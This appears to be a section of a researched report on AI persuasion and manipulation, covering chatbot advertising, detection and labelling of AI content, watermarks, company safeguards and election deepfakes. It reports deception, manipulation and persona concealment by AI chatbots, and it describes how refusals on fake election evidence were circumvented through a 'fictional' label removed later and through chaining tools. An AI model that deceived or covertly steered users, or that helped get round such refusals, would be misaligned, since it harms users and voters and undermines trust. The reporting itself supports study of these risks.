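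Users may have a simple defence, which is to ask for a comparison table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested 12 models with instructions to favour sponsors and found that this short request removed the instructions' effect in all of them, except when the sponsored products were harmful. A table makes it harder to describe one product warmly and neglect the rest. But users have to think of asking for one, and most shoppers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment saw no reason to be suspicious.

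### Advertising in ChatGPT and shopping by AI agents

OpenAI introduced advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August, they were generating revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is less than a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users. The company describes advertising as a way to pay for the free version. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers grew from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. By then, advertisements were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

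When ChatGPT serves ads, a language model interprets what the user wants from several turns of the conversation, and advertisers then compete in an auction for the space (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). A search engine might receive only the words "running shoes", but a ChatGPT conversation may also reveal that the user has a sore knee and wants to lose weight before a wedding.

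OpenAI says it labels advertisements in ChatGPT, keeps them separate from the chatbot's answers and does not let them influence the answers. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) adds that the company tries to keep them out of conversations in which users are emotionally vulnerable. Microsoft has also promised to keep advertising separate from its chatbot's answers, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026).

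If the companies keep these promises, a closer comparison for their current advertising than Salvi and colleagues' figure of 61.2% is the 26.8% of people who chose a sponsored book when the chatbot merely listed such books first. The larger figure shows what a company could gain by breaking its promise. Outsiders would struggle to detect a small bias in the answers because they cannot see the system prompt or know what the model would have recommended without it.

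A chatbot can also recommend products too favorably when nobody has paid for the recommendation. Joshi and colleagues cite research suggesting that training on human approval makes models more likely to recommend products even when they have negative or uncertain information about them. Separating advertisements from answers would not correct that bias.

AI agents that complete purchases could give users even less chance to compare options. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) cites Microsoft's Copilot Checkout, which lets people buy products inside the company's chatbot. Salvi and colleagues cite an estimate that 23% of American consumers made a purchase with some help from AI in December 2025, though that figure includes people who only asked for advice.

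Advertisers also have a reason to address the agent instead of the person. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines services that supply advertisements to AI agents, and cites research on attacks that use advertisements to manipulate agents browsing the web. A customer who sees only the final purchase would not know that an advertisement had affected it. A customer who gave precise instructions, such as a maximum price and a minimum battery life, could at least check whether the purchase met them.

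### Doesn't all selling persuade?

A company might reply that shop assistants also flatter customers and recommend whatever earns them a commission. Some evidence supports this defence. Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar in place of their chosen book, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as everyone else. Most also stuck to that decision after learning what the chatbot had been doing. If they liked the book, the outcome may not have harmed them.

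But the test was weak because participants decided before reading the book, so they were still relying on the chatbot's description. The catalogue also contained only popular, well-reviewed titles, which made a bad choice unlikely. A chatbot that steered people towards an expensive loan could do far more damage.

After people learned about the persuasion, the share who kept their book also fell by about five percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot. Only about a third had kept it at first, so roughly one in seven of them switched to the dollar. The share did not clearly change among people who had used the search page, where the researchers had also favoured sponsored books. Some people evidently objected to how the chatbot had influenced them, which is evidence of process harm.

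The comparison with a shop assistant also depends on what the customer believes about the chatbot. People know that an assistant in a shoe shop wants to sell shoes, so they can discount the advice. This works fairly well with a chatbot on a shoe shop's website, but badly with a general-purpose chatbot that people also consult about medical results and family quarrels. They have reason to expect advice from it rather than a sales pitch.

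A chatbot can manipulate people even when it is obviously selling something. If it invents doubts about other novels to sell a sponsored one, it is manipulating the reader, just as a human bookseller who did the same would be.

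## Can people recognise AI, and does a label protect them?

People are poor at recognising AI when someone has set it up to pass for a person. Labels that only identify it as AI have barely changed how persuasive it is. In one experiment, telling people a chatbot's goal halved its effect on their opinions. European law now requires the AI label, but not disclosure of the goal.

### Written text

In many studies, people trying to tell AI text from human text score close to 50%, which is what they would get by guessing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether AI had written personal profiles and were right 50% to 52% of the time. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. Readers of poetry scored 46.6% and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty.

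Experience seems to help with some kinds of writing. The same paper cites research in which people who wrote with language models every day identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to the phrases that revealed it. University lecturers did less well with academic writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of detection studies, reports that 63 lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones.

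People may also wrongly treat falsehood as a sign that AI wrote a text. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants identified 58.6% of false AI-written texts as AI, but only 44.6% of truthful ones. If so, accurate AI text will tend to pass as human, and a propagandist could build up a fake account's reputation with true posts before spreading a false one.

### Live conversation

The Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, measures whether a machine can pass for a person in a typed conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had 126 students and 158 online workers take part in five-minute chats. In each round, a questioner talked with a person and an AI system at the same time, then chose which was human.

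When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had instructions to act as an introverted young person who used slang, questioners picked it as the human over the real person 73% of the time. They did much worse than guessing, so they evidently noticed differences between the two, but the AI fitted their idea of a human better than the real person did. They picked GPT-4.5 only 36% of the time when it had no persona. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, so they could usually recognise a weak imitation.

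Questioners trying to tell people from AI most often used small talk, and questions about the weather or human experiences tended to help least. They did best when they wrote something strange or told the other side to ignore its previous instructions. Ignorance was also a useful sign that the other side was human, because people are more likely than language models to have gaps in their knowledge. But few people would test a friendly stranger in these ways, and in the scam study by Gressel and colleagues, models instructed to maintain a human persona never disclosed that they were AI.

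The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people took GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time. This figure comes from five-minute conversations, so it does not show how often people would mistake an AI-written article or email for a person's work. In Jones and Bergen's test, questioners judged the same model to be the human only 21% of the time. They could compare it directly with a person, and it had not been given a persona.

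A figure such as 77% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the same judges recognised real people. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), a preprint with the same title as the study behind the 77% figure, reported that participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time. Averaging their 46% success rate with GPT-4 and 67% with real people gives an accuracy of about 57%, slightly better than chance.

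Results from older models probably understate how hard it now is to recognise AI. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), GPT-3.5 passed in 20% of games and the best version of GPT-4 in 49.7%. Research also takes time to publish. *Interrupting the Chain* came out in August 2026 but tested some models that companies had long since replaced, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. People might learn to spot newer models, but the evidence is mixed. Those who knew more about language models tended to be better at detecting them in the 2023 study, but not consistently in the 2025 one.

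### Voices and video

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they recognised about 60% of the AI voices. Earlier tests, cited in the paper's 2024 preprint, had found overall accuracy of 70% to 73%.

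In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) used a commercial service to clone voices from about four minutes of recordings per speaker. They also tested generic AI voices that did not imitate anyone. The table shows how often listeners judged each kind of voice to be human, and the accuracy this implies if half the voices were AI.

| Voices in the test | AI judged human | Real people judged human | Average accuracy |
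|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI voices and real people | 41% | 81% | 70% |
| Voice clones and real people | 58% | 62% | 52% |

Both tests used the same recordings of real people, but listeners were much less likely to accept them as human when comparing them with clones. Better imitations therefore made people doubt real voices as well as believe fake ones.

These results do not show whether parents could tell a clone of their own child's voice from the real one. Lavan and colleagues used single sentences spoken by strangers, and removed breaths and hesitations that might have helped listeners. A parent knows their child's voice far better, but may be frightened and listening over a poor telephone line.

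The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people find combinations of video, sound and text easier to detect than text or sound alone. Even so, Ashraf cites an average accuracy of 55.5% across studies of deepfakes. Warning labels only partly help people recognise AI-generated content. In one study cited by the safety report, they raised people's accuracy at identifying AI-generated videos from 10.7% to 21.6%.

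### The labels the law requires

Four of the duties in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act concern chatbots and AI-generated content. A provider is the company that supplies an AI system, and a deployer is a person or organisation that uses one professionally.

| Duty | Who must comply | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are interacting with AI | Provider | It is already obvious |
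| Mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it | Provider | Minor edits |
| Label deepfakes visibly | Deployer | Lighter rules for art and satire |
| Label AI-written text on matters of public interest | Deployer | A person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility |

These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028. Systems already on the market had longer to add machine-readable marks. AI World's *Anthropic starts watermarking Claude's output* (2026) put the deadline at the end of the year, while BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* reported that the marking duty took effect on 2 December.

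The European Commission published a code of practice in June 2026 that explains how to mark and label content. Signing is voluntary, but in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance. About 190 organisations had signed by August, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026).

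American states have passed narrower laws. California's, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. This is closer to a ban on deception because it depends on the operator's intent, while the EU's disclosure duty applies whether or not the operator means to deceive. Utah's 2024 law, as amended in 2025, requires a business to disclose its use of generative AI when a customer clearly asks. New York requires companion chatbots to tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues.

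### Does an AI label make people harder to persuade?

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as paying college athletes (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025). Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were not told who wrote it. The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

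The AI label made no significant difference to opinions, judgments of accuracy or willingness to share the message. Participants had noticed the label, as 94.6% of those who saw it believed it. Its estimated effect compared with no label was 0.11 points, with a plausible range from about −1.7 to 2. Older people, however, responded about three points less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

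This result may not apply to every label. The word "expert" may have made the AI seem more credible, and the researchers had corrected the messages' factual errors, so readers had less reason to distrust them. Deepfake labels also give a different kind of information. They tell viewers that the event shown may never have happened, whereas knowing that a machine wrote an argument for paying athletes does not make the argument less sound.

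Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) avoided the problem with the word "expert" in a chatbot experiment, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They recruited 1,500 British adults in the week before Article 50 took effect. All talked with the same chatbot, which argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign and was instructed not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them. One group saw no disclosure. A second group saw a card with the EU's label for AI-generated content before the chat and a banner throughout it. The third group's card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

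| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

Of the participants who saw only the AI label, 97.8% remembered it, but it added little to what they already knew. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% to 99% of participants said they had been talking with an AI chatbot. They probably recognised it by its long, polished answers. The Turing tests produced such different results because the systems in them were set up to pass for people.

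### Why purpose may matter more than identity

People who know that a chatbot is AI may still not know whether it is giving them a balanced account. If they know it has been instructed to argue for one side, they have a reason to ask what it has left out. Participants who saw the instructions argued back more in their minds and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They did not report being significantly angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages than the group without a disclosure, so the smaller effect was not due to people leaving early.

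It is unclear which part of the card made the difference, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the instructions only as a package. Everyone already knew that a campaign promoting the policy had contacted them, so most could have guessed that the chatbot was not neutral. The order to hide its purpose may have been the most damaging detail.

Other experiments suggest that disclosing a persuader's purpose does not always work this well. Participants in Lin and colleagues' election study knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, but it still changed their preferences. In Salvi and colleagues' shopping experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels did not clearly reduce the share of people who chose a sponsored book. A general warning may be easier to ignore than a chatbot's actual instructions. Shoppers may also not have minded being steered towards one popular novel instead of another.

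A smaller shift in opinion is not necessarily an improvement. If the chatbot's evidence was sound, some participants may have rejected good reasons because they disliked the campaign's methods. The experiment measured how far opinions moved, but not whether people got better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Disclosure also depends on the operator describing its instructions honestly, which a covert propagandist would not do.

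### How watermarks work and fail

Visible labels depend on someone choosing to add them. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself that software can detect. Anthropic's text watermark, a version of a method published by Google DeepMind, works as follows:

1. The language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, "grey" and "overcast" might be equally likely.
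2. Normally, a random number settles the choice. With a watermark, a secret key and the last few words settle it instead.
3. The model repeats this throughout the text. The choices still look random to a reader.
4. Someone with the key can later check whether the words match the choices it would have produced more often than chance would explain.

In a simplified example, a text contains 200 choices between two equally good words. Someone writing without the key would match it about 100 times by luck, while the watermarked text would match it all 200 times. If an editor then remade 120 of the choices, about half of the new words would match by luck, leaving around 140 matches. The chance of getting that many by luck alone is less than one in ten million, so the watermark would still be detectable. If the editor remade all 200 choices, it would no longer be detectable.

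Short texts are harder to identify. With only ten choices, a person's writing would match the key seven or more times by chance about one time in six. Many social media comments and scam messages are therefore too short for reliable detection. Factual statements and computer code are also harder to identify because they leave the model fewer choices. A detector can recognise only watermarks whose key it has, so a negative result for Claude does not rule out that another company's model wrote the text.

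A positive watermark result can also mislead. If someone writes an article in Polish and asks Claude to translate it, the English version will carry a watermark even though the ideas are the author's. The watermark shows that Claude probably chose many of the words, but it doesn't show whether the text is false or whether anyone meant to deceive.

Images, sound and video can also carry watermarks, though skilled users can remove them. Downloadable models are a bigger problem because people who run them on their own computers can switch off the watermarking, which gives those most determined to deceive an easy way to avoid it.

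### Provenance data

Provenance data records where a file came from and how it was edited. Camera manufacturers, photo-editing software and AI companies use the C2PA standard for this. Under the standard, a camera or program writes the record into the file's metadata, the information stored alongside the picture, and adds a cryptographic signature. Software can check the signature to see who issued the record and whether the file has changed since.

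A signed record in an image file's metadata can help establish that a photograph is genuine, as well as identify AI images. But the record is easier to lose than a watermark, because it is not part of the picture. A screenshot copies the picture without the record, and some websites strip metadata from uploaded files. A photograph with no record could be fake or could come from an old camera. A camera can also correctly sign a photograph of a staged event, so the signature does not show that the event was genuine.

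Ashraf describes findings from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that people distrusted authentic content more when its provenance information appeared incomplete or falsified than when it had none. A newspaper could therefore damage trust in a genuine photograph by cropping it with software that breaks its provenance record. The broken record would also give a politician shown in the photograph another excuse to call it fake.

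Ashraf also expects fraudsters to attack provenance systems, for example by corrupting the records of genuine files. A complete record can support a file's authenticity, but a missing or broken one is weak evidence that the file is fake until most cameras, editing programs and websites preserve provenance data.

### Is disclosure owed to people anyway?

A label might be worth requiring even if it does not change anyone's opinion, because people have reasons to care whether they are talking with a person. Someone may confide in a stranger because they believe the stranger understands grief from experience, or spend an hour answering an opponent who seems sincere. A chatbot that poses as human denies them the chance to decide whether they want that conversation. On this view, members of the Reddit forum in the Zurich experiment had a right to know that the rape survivor was invented, whether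 or not the story persuaded them.

Similarly, a surgeon should tell a patient about a financial interest in an operation even if most patients would go ahead regardless. Disclosure respects the patient's right to decide, and its value does not depend on how many patients change their minds.

Labels also have drawbacks. Gallegos and colleagues cite research by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi in which people distrusted headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true or written by humans, because they assumed that AI had done all the work. A journalist who used AI only to tidy up a report could lose readers' trust unfairly. People who see labels everywhere may also stop noticing them, or assume that anything without one is genuine.

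These drawbacks are a better argument for labelling selectively than for allowing chatbots to pose as people. A short notice is a small burden for an honest business, and it corrects a false belief when users would otherwise think they were talking with a person. It does much less for people who already know they are using a chatbot. They may still not know who gave the chatbot its instructions or what it is meant to get them to do, and the argument from respect applies at least as strongly to disclosing that information.

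## What do AI companies do to prevent manipulation, and does it work?

AI companies train models to refuse harmful requests, ban some uses, filter messages, monitor accounts and test models before release. These safeguards work best against requests that are objectionable no matter who makes them. In the Brennan Center's tests before the 2026 midterms, chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but every AI tool the researchers asked for fake evidence of election fraud produced some.

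### Five layers of protection

During post-training, developers reward a model for declining certain requests and answering honestly. Before release, testers check it for dangerous abilities. Developers also set rules for what customers may do with the model. Filters, often smaller models called classifiers, check requests and replies for forbidden content, and investigators look for abuse across whole accounts.

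| Layer | Where it helps most | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Openly harmful requests, and bad habits the model might otherwise learn | Requests whose purpose the user hides |
| Usage rules | Businesses and campaigns that want to keep their accounts | Criminals, and the developer's own products |
| Filters | Messages with recognisable content, such as threats | Messages that are harmless one at a time |
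| Account monitoring | Organised misuse across many conversations | Activity on other services or private computers |
| Tests before release | Manipulative behaviour learned in training | Instructions that a business adds later |

Most of these layers target misuse by outsiders. Monitoring can stop an operation, but sometimes only after it has reached the public. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that some legitimate news outlets had already published the operatives' work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes influence operations and scams that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

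Training and testing are the main defences against manipulation that a model learns by accident, but testing only helps if the company acts on the results. OpenAI, for example, released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite its testers' reservations.

Company safeguards have the hardest time stopping chatbots that are designed to steer people. A developer can suspend a shop that tells its chatbot to make customers feel guilty, but it has to enforce the rules against itself when it wants its own chatbot to keep people talking.

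### How safety frameworks treat manipulation

Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and how they will respond if a model has them. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a "critical capability level", a threshold beyond which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this would be likely to cause severe harm.

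Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, had not reached the level. The model changed beliefs more than material made without generative AI did, but it was not clearly more effective than earlier Gemini models. A model can stay below such a high threshold and still be manipulative. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics in 30% of its replies when told to.

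OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The company dropped persuasion in April 2025 because it wanted the framework to cover a narrower set of severe harms. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), last updated that October, still relies on these three methods.

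There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's decision. A persuasive model can do little damage until someone uses it to reach an audience, so a laboratory score is a poor measure of danger. Also, nearly every capable model is now persuasive. But investigations start only after release, and OpenAI has no published threshold at which persuasiveness alone would delay a release.

Anthropic has focused more on how the model itself behaves. Under the constitution it published in January 2026, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. Businesses may give Claude another name and personality, but they may not use it to manipulate customers against their interests. Claude should never deny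 being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

These honesty rules apply to what Claude itself asserts. A one-sided essay that a user has asked for does not break them, so whether Claude should write it depends on the harm it might do. A written rule also does not guarantee that a model will follow it. In the scam study by Gressel and colleagues, Claude 3.7, an earlier model, was among those that never admitted to being AI.

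Anthropic has also tested whether its models could plan and run an influence operation without human prompting. Its *Election safeguards update* reports that the latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards in place. When the company removed the safeguards to measure the models' underlying abilities, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks. Anthropic judged that the models would still need substantial human direction.

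### Harmless messages with a harmful purpose

The same chatbot text can be harmless or harmful, depending on what the user does with it. A lonely person and a fraudster might both ask a chatbot to improve the message "I thought of you when I saw the sea this morning". A request for 40 short comments against a local tax, each in a different voice, could come from a teacher preparing a lesson on propaganda or from someone with 40 fake accounts.

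This is why filters that check one message at a time did badly on romance-baiting conversations. Checking whole conversations or accounts gives a company more evidence of intent, but it means reading more of what people write in private.

When misuse is rare, false alarms are also a serious problem. If 1,000 out of a million conversations are part of a manipulative scheme, a filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 900 manipulative conversations and 9,990 innocent ones. If a company blocked every flagged conversation, about 11 in 12 of the conversations it blocked would be innocent.

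AI companies can get around the problem by restricting the scale of an activity instead of its content. OpenAI prohibits "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, but lets campaigns use ChatGPT for translation, internal briefings and everyday writing. Bernard (2026) points out in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that OpenAI's formal policy goes further and bans any use for political campaigning.

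### How chatbots handled election conspiracy theories

The Brennan Center ran its main tests between February and August 2026. According to Bode and Groome, the six chatbots were Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT-4o, Grok, DeepSeek and Perplexity's Sonar. The researchers used the profiles and posts of real election deniers to pose as people sympathetic to conspiracy theories. They asked about rigged voting machines, mass voter fraud and voting by non-citizens, and kept pressing when a chatbot disagreed.

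None of the chatbots endorsed a conspiracy theory. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, had expected sycophancy to make them agree with users. He told Hendrix (2026), in the interview *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that the chatbots often praised the user's patriotism or sympathised with their suspicions, but still presented evidence against the theory.

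The details were less reliable. A third of the responses contained a factual error, a third had broken links or misleading citations, and half had at least one of these problems. Claude, for example, correctly rejected the idea that bribing one election worker could rig an election, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present. Some of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

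Other tests gave broadly similar results. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, found that no model affirmed misleading election claims more than 4% of the time, though Meta's Muse Spark gave ambiguous or hedging answers to 22% of them and Gemini to 18%. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), every chatbot rejected the false premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

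But old conspiracy theories are an easier test than a new rumour about a candidate, because journalists and officials have spent years rebutting them. On 20 October 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico of misconduct, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated falsehoods from it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

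Results from the United States may not apply elsewhere either. The campaign group Ekō found that Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok gave false or misleading information and recommended candidates before Brazil's 2026 elections, as the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026) reports.

### How easily AI tools made fake evidence

The Brennan Center's researchers then asked the chatbots to help them produce fake evidence for the same conspiracy theories. All of them gave advice on making content convincing, but most refused to write 100 prompts that anyone could paste into an image or video generator. Grok wrote them, noting that "Election disinformation isn't listed in disallowed activities".

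Every tool that received the prompts made convincing fakes, "at least a decent number" from each, according to Norden. The fakes included a person stuffing a pile of postal ballots into a drop box and an official-looking memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes an Atlantic article that also mentions deepfake videos of government officials. The tools sometimes added unrequested persuasive details, such as government seals.

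Safeguards against such images were already weak in 2024, when the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* found that leading image generators produced election disinformation in 41% of tests. This figure can't be compared directly with the Brennan Center's results because the tools and prompts were different.

The difference between text and images is partly due to the difficulty of judging a user's intent. A chatbot can reject the false claim that voting machines switched millions of votes without knowing anything about the user. But a user could want a picture of someone stuffing a ballot box for a thriller, a training course for election staff or a hoax.

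Some refusals were also easy to get around. One version of ChatGPT declined to make a fake Homeland Security memo but offered one labeled as fictional. A faster version of ChatGPT then removed the label on request. When the researchers asked Runway, a video and image generator, for a picture of someone tampering with postal ballots, it showed ordinary mail instead. They uploaded the picture to Gemini, which added the ballots.

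The researchers repeated the image tests in October. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that of the six image generators, only OpenAI's showed real safety improvements. ChatGPT now responded to prompts about election fraud with cartoons, and its faster version no longer produced a realistic memo. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI made a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled. Image generators can respond differently to the same prompt, so a single changed answer is weak evidence that a company changed its policy.

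OpenAI's use of cartoons is promising because the company does not have to guess the user's intentions. Satirists can still use the pictures, and few people would mistake them for photographs if someone used them in a hoax. But the measure does not cover text, and a hoaxer could try to make the cartoon realistic with another company's tool.

### Recognising AI-made images

Most of the chatbots also failed to recognise the AI-made images, audio and video as fake when the researchers uploaded them and asked whether they were authentic. This happened even with images the chatbots had generated themselves. Some credited the pictures to real photographers or linked them to real events.

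California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires companies to put provenance data in the images their tools generate and to offer a free detection tool. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots still did not look for this data when the Brennan Center tested them again. Norden named Gemini as the exception. It checked the metadata, became more accurate, and warned users that a missing label does not settle whether an image is AI-generated.

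The law does not require one company's tool to read another's labels. OpenAI has started using Google's SynthID watermark, but its public checking tool checks only whether an image was made with OpenAI's products. A voter who finds a suspicious picture may therefore have to try several tools.

### Company measures for the midterms

Three of the largest developers published plans for the 2026 elections. They concentrated on directing voters to official information and labelling AI-made media.

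| Company | Voting information | AI-made media |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Registration and polling information from the non-profit Democracy Works, and live results from the Associated Press | Invisible watermarks, provenance data, and cartoons for scenes of election interference |
| Google | Official data, Democracy Works information and Associated Press results | Invisible watermarks, and detection of them in Gemini |
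| Anthropic | A banner linking to Democracy Works' voter guide | None needed, because its models do not generate images, audio or video |

Google's *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* describes helping people spot AI-generated content as part of giving voters reliable information. OpenAI refused to run political advertisements.

Other companies published less. In June, Bernard found that Meta's election plan covered labels for AI content on its platforms but not safeguards for its own chatbot. Microsoft did not appear to have updated its 2024 commitments, and xAI had no clear election policy. Norden could no longer find the website for the accord that technology companies signed in Munich before the 2024 elections, or any recent reports on whether they had kept their promises.

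Better voting information reduces the harm from wrong answers about deadlines and polling places, and watermarks help only if someone checks them. Neither measure would have done much about the deepfake advertisements in the midterms, which often had known sponsors and plainly artificial content. AI-generated video of public figures used to be off-limits, but CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) describes how some platforms were making it normal.

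### Models that anyone can retrain

The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the numerical values that determine how it works. Someone who runs the model on a private computer can leave out the filters, and the developer has no account to monitor. Further training can also remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Developers can still set usage rules. Meta prohibits using its Llama models to create or promote disinformation, but it would have to discover a breach before it could act.

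Hackenburg and colleagues made a small downloadable model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, so a propagandist may lose little persuasive power by using a small model.

Testing before release is the only safeguard that still works fully for open-weight models, because the developer can still decide not to publish the weights, which cannot be recalled once they are public. The test must measure what the model can do after someone has retrained it to manipulate people, not just how the original version behaves. After release, social media companies can still block fake accounts and banks can still block suspicious payments, whichever model wrote the messages.

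### The cost of refusing too much

Companies could prevent more manipulation by stopping their AI from discussing politics at all. Google came close before the 2024 elections, when it restricted election answers in Gemini, AI search summaries and several other products because users depended on it for reliable information. By June 2026, Bernard found that Gemini and Google's AI Mode were answering election questions again.

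A blanket refusal prevents wrong answers, but it also withholds correct ones. Someone who asks whether voting machines are rigged and gets no answer may turn to a website that says they are. In the Brennan Center's results, the chatbots argued against conspiracy theories every time, which suggests that refusing to answer would be a real loss to users.

Persuasion is also an ordinary part of democracy. A tenant who writes poor English may want help with a forceful letter to a councillor, and a small charity may need a petition it could not afford to commission. A rule against all political persuasion would deny them this help, while a well-funded campaign could hire writers or run its own model.

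When OpenAI and Anthropic measure political bias, they count a model's refusals to discuss some political topics against it. Bernard questions whether refusing is a sign of bias, and suggests that the idea reflects right-wing complaints about censorship. Refusals can still favour one side, for example if a chatbot writes a speech for a higher minimum wage but declines to write one against it. Companies can check for this by making matching requests from both sides and comparing how often the model refuses. But a model that passes this test could still be willing to help both sides deceive voters.

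## What can the law do about AI in political speech?

Most American states now have laws on election deepfakes, but federal judges in California, Hawaii and Montana have ruled that their states' laws violate, or probably violate, the right to free speech. The European Union relies mainly on duties for advertisers and large platforms, while South Korea bans election deepfakes for 90 days before a vote. All these rules work poorly against a fake that appears in the last week of a campaign, and few of them apply to a chatbot that persuades people with words alone.

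### Why political lies are often lawful

A candidate who lies about an opponent's voting record usually breaks no law, although a company can be fined for lying about its product. In the United States, the First Amendment protects political speech especially strongly, including many false statements. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving a military medal. The main exceptions, such as defamation and fraud, generally require harm to a particular victim. A politician who sues for defamation must also prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was.

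One reason to protect even false speech is that someone in government would have to decide what is false, and governments have an interest in silencing their critics. In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, a maker of satirical political videos, posted a mock advertisement, labelled as parody, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, a Democrat like Harris, denounced the video and signed new laws on election deepfakes that September. Kohls's lawyers sued minutes after the signing, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024).

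### State laws and how candidates used them

By August 2026, 29 states had election deepfake laws in effect, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count reported in Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). Courts had permanently blocked such laws in two more states, California and Hawaii. In January, Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States* counted 28 states with such laws, and more than half of those laws applied only within a set number of days before an election.

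Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes for a period before an election, and Maryland bans them all year. Minnesota's ban covers even labelled deepfakes if the person spreading them intends to injure a candidate or influence the result, as WashU Law's *Political Media* explains. The other states require a disclaimer, and Colorado and Utah also require details such as who made the deepfake and when. California's AB 2655 would have made large platforms remove or label deceptive election content that users reported.

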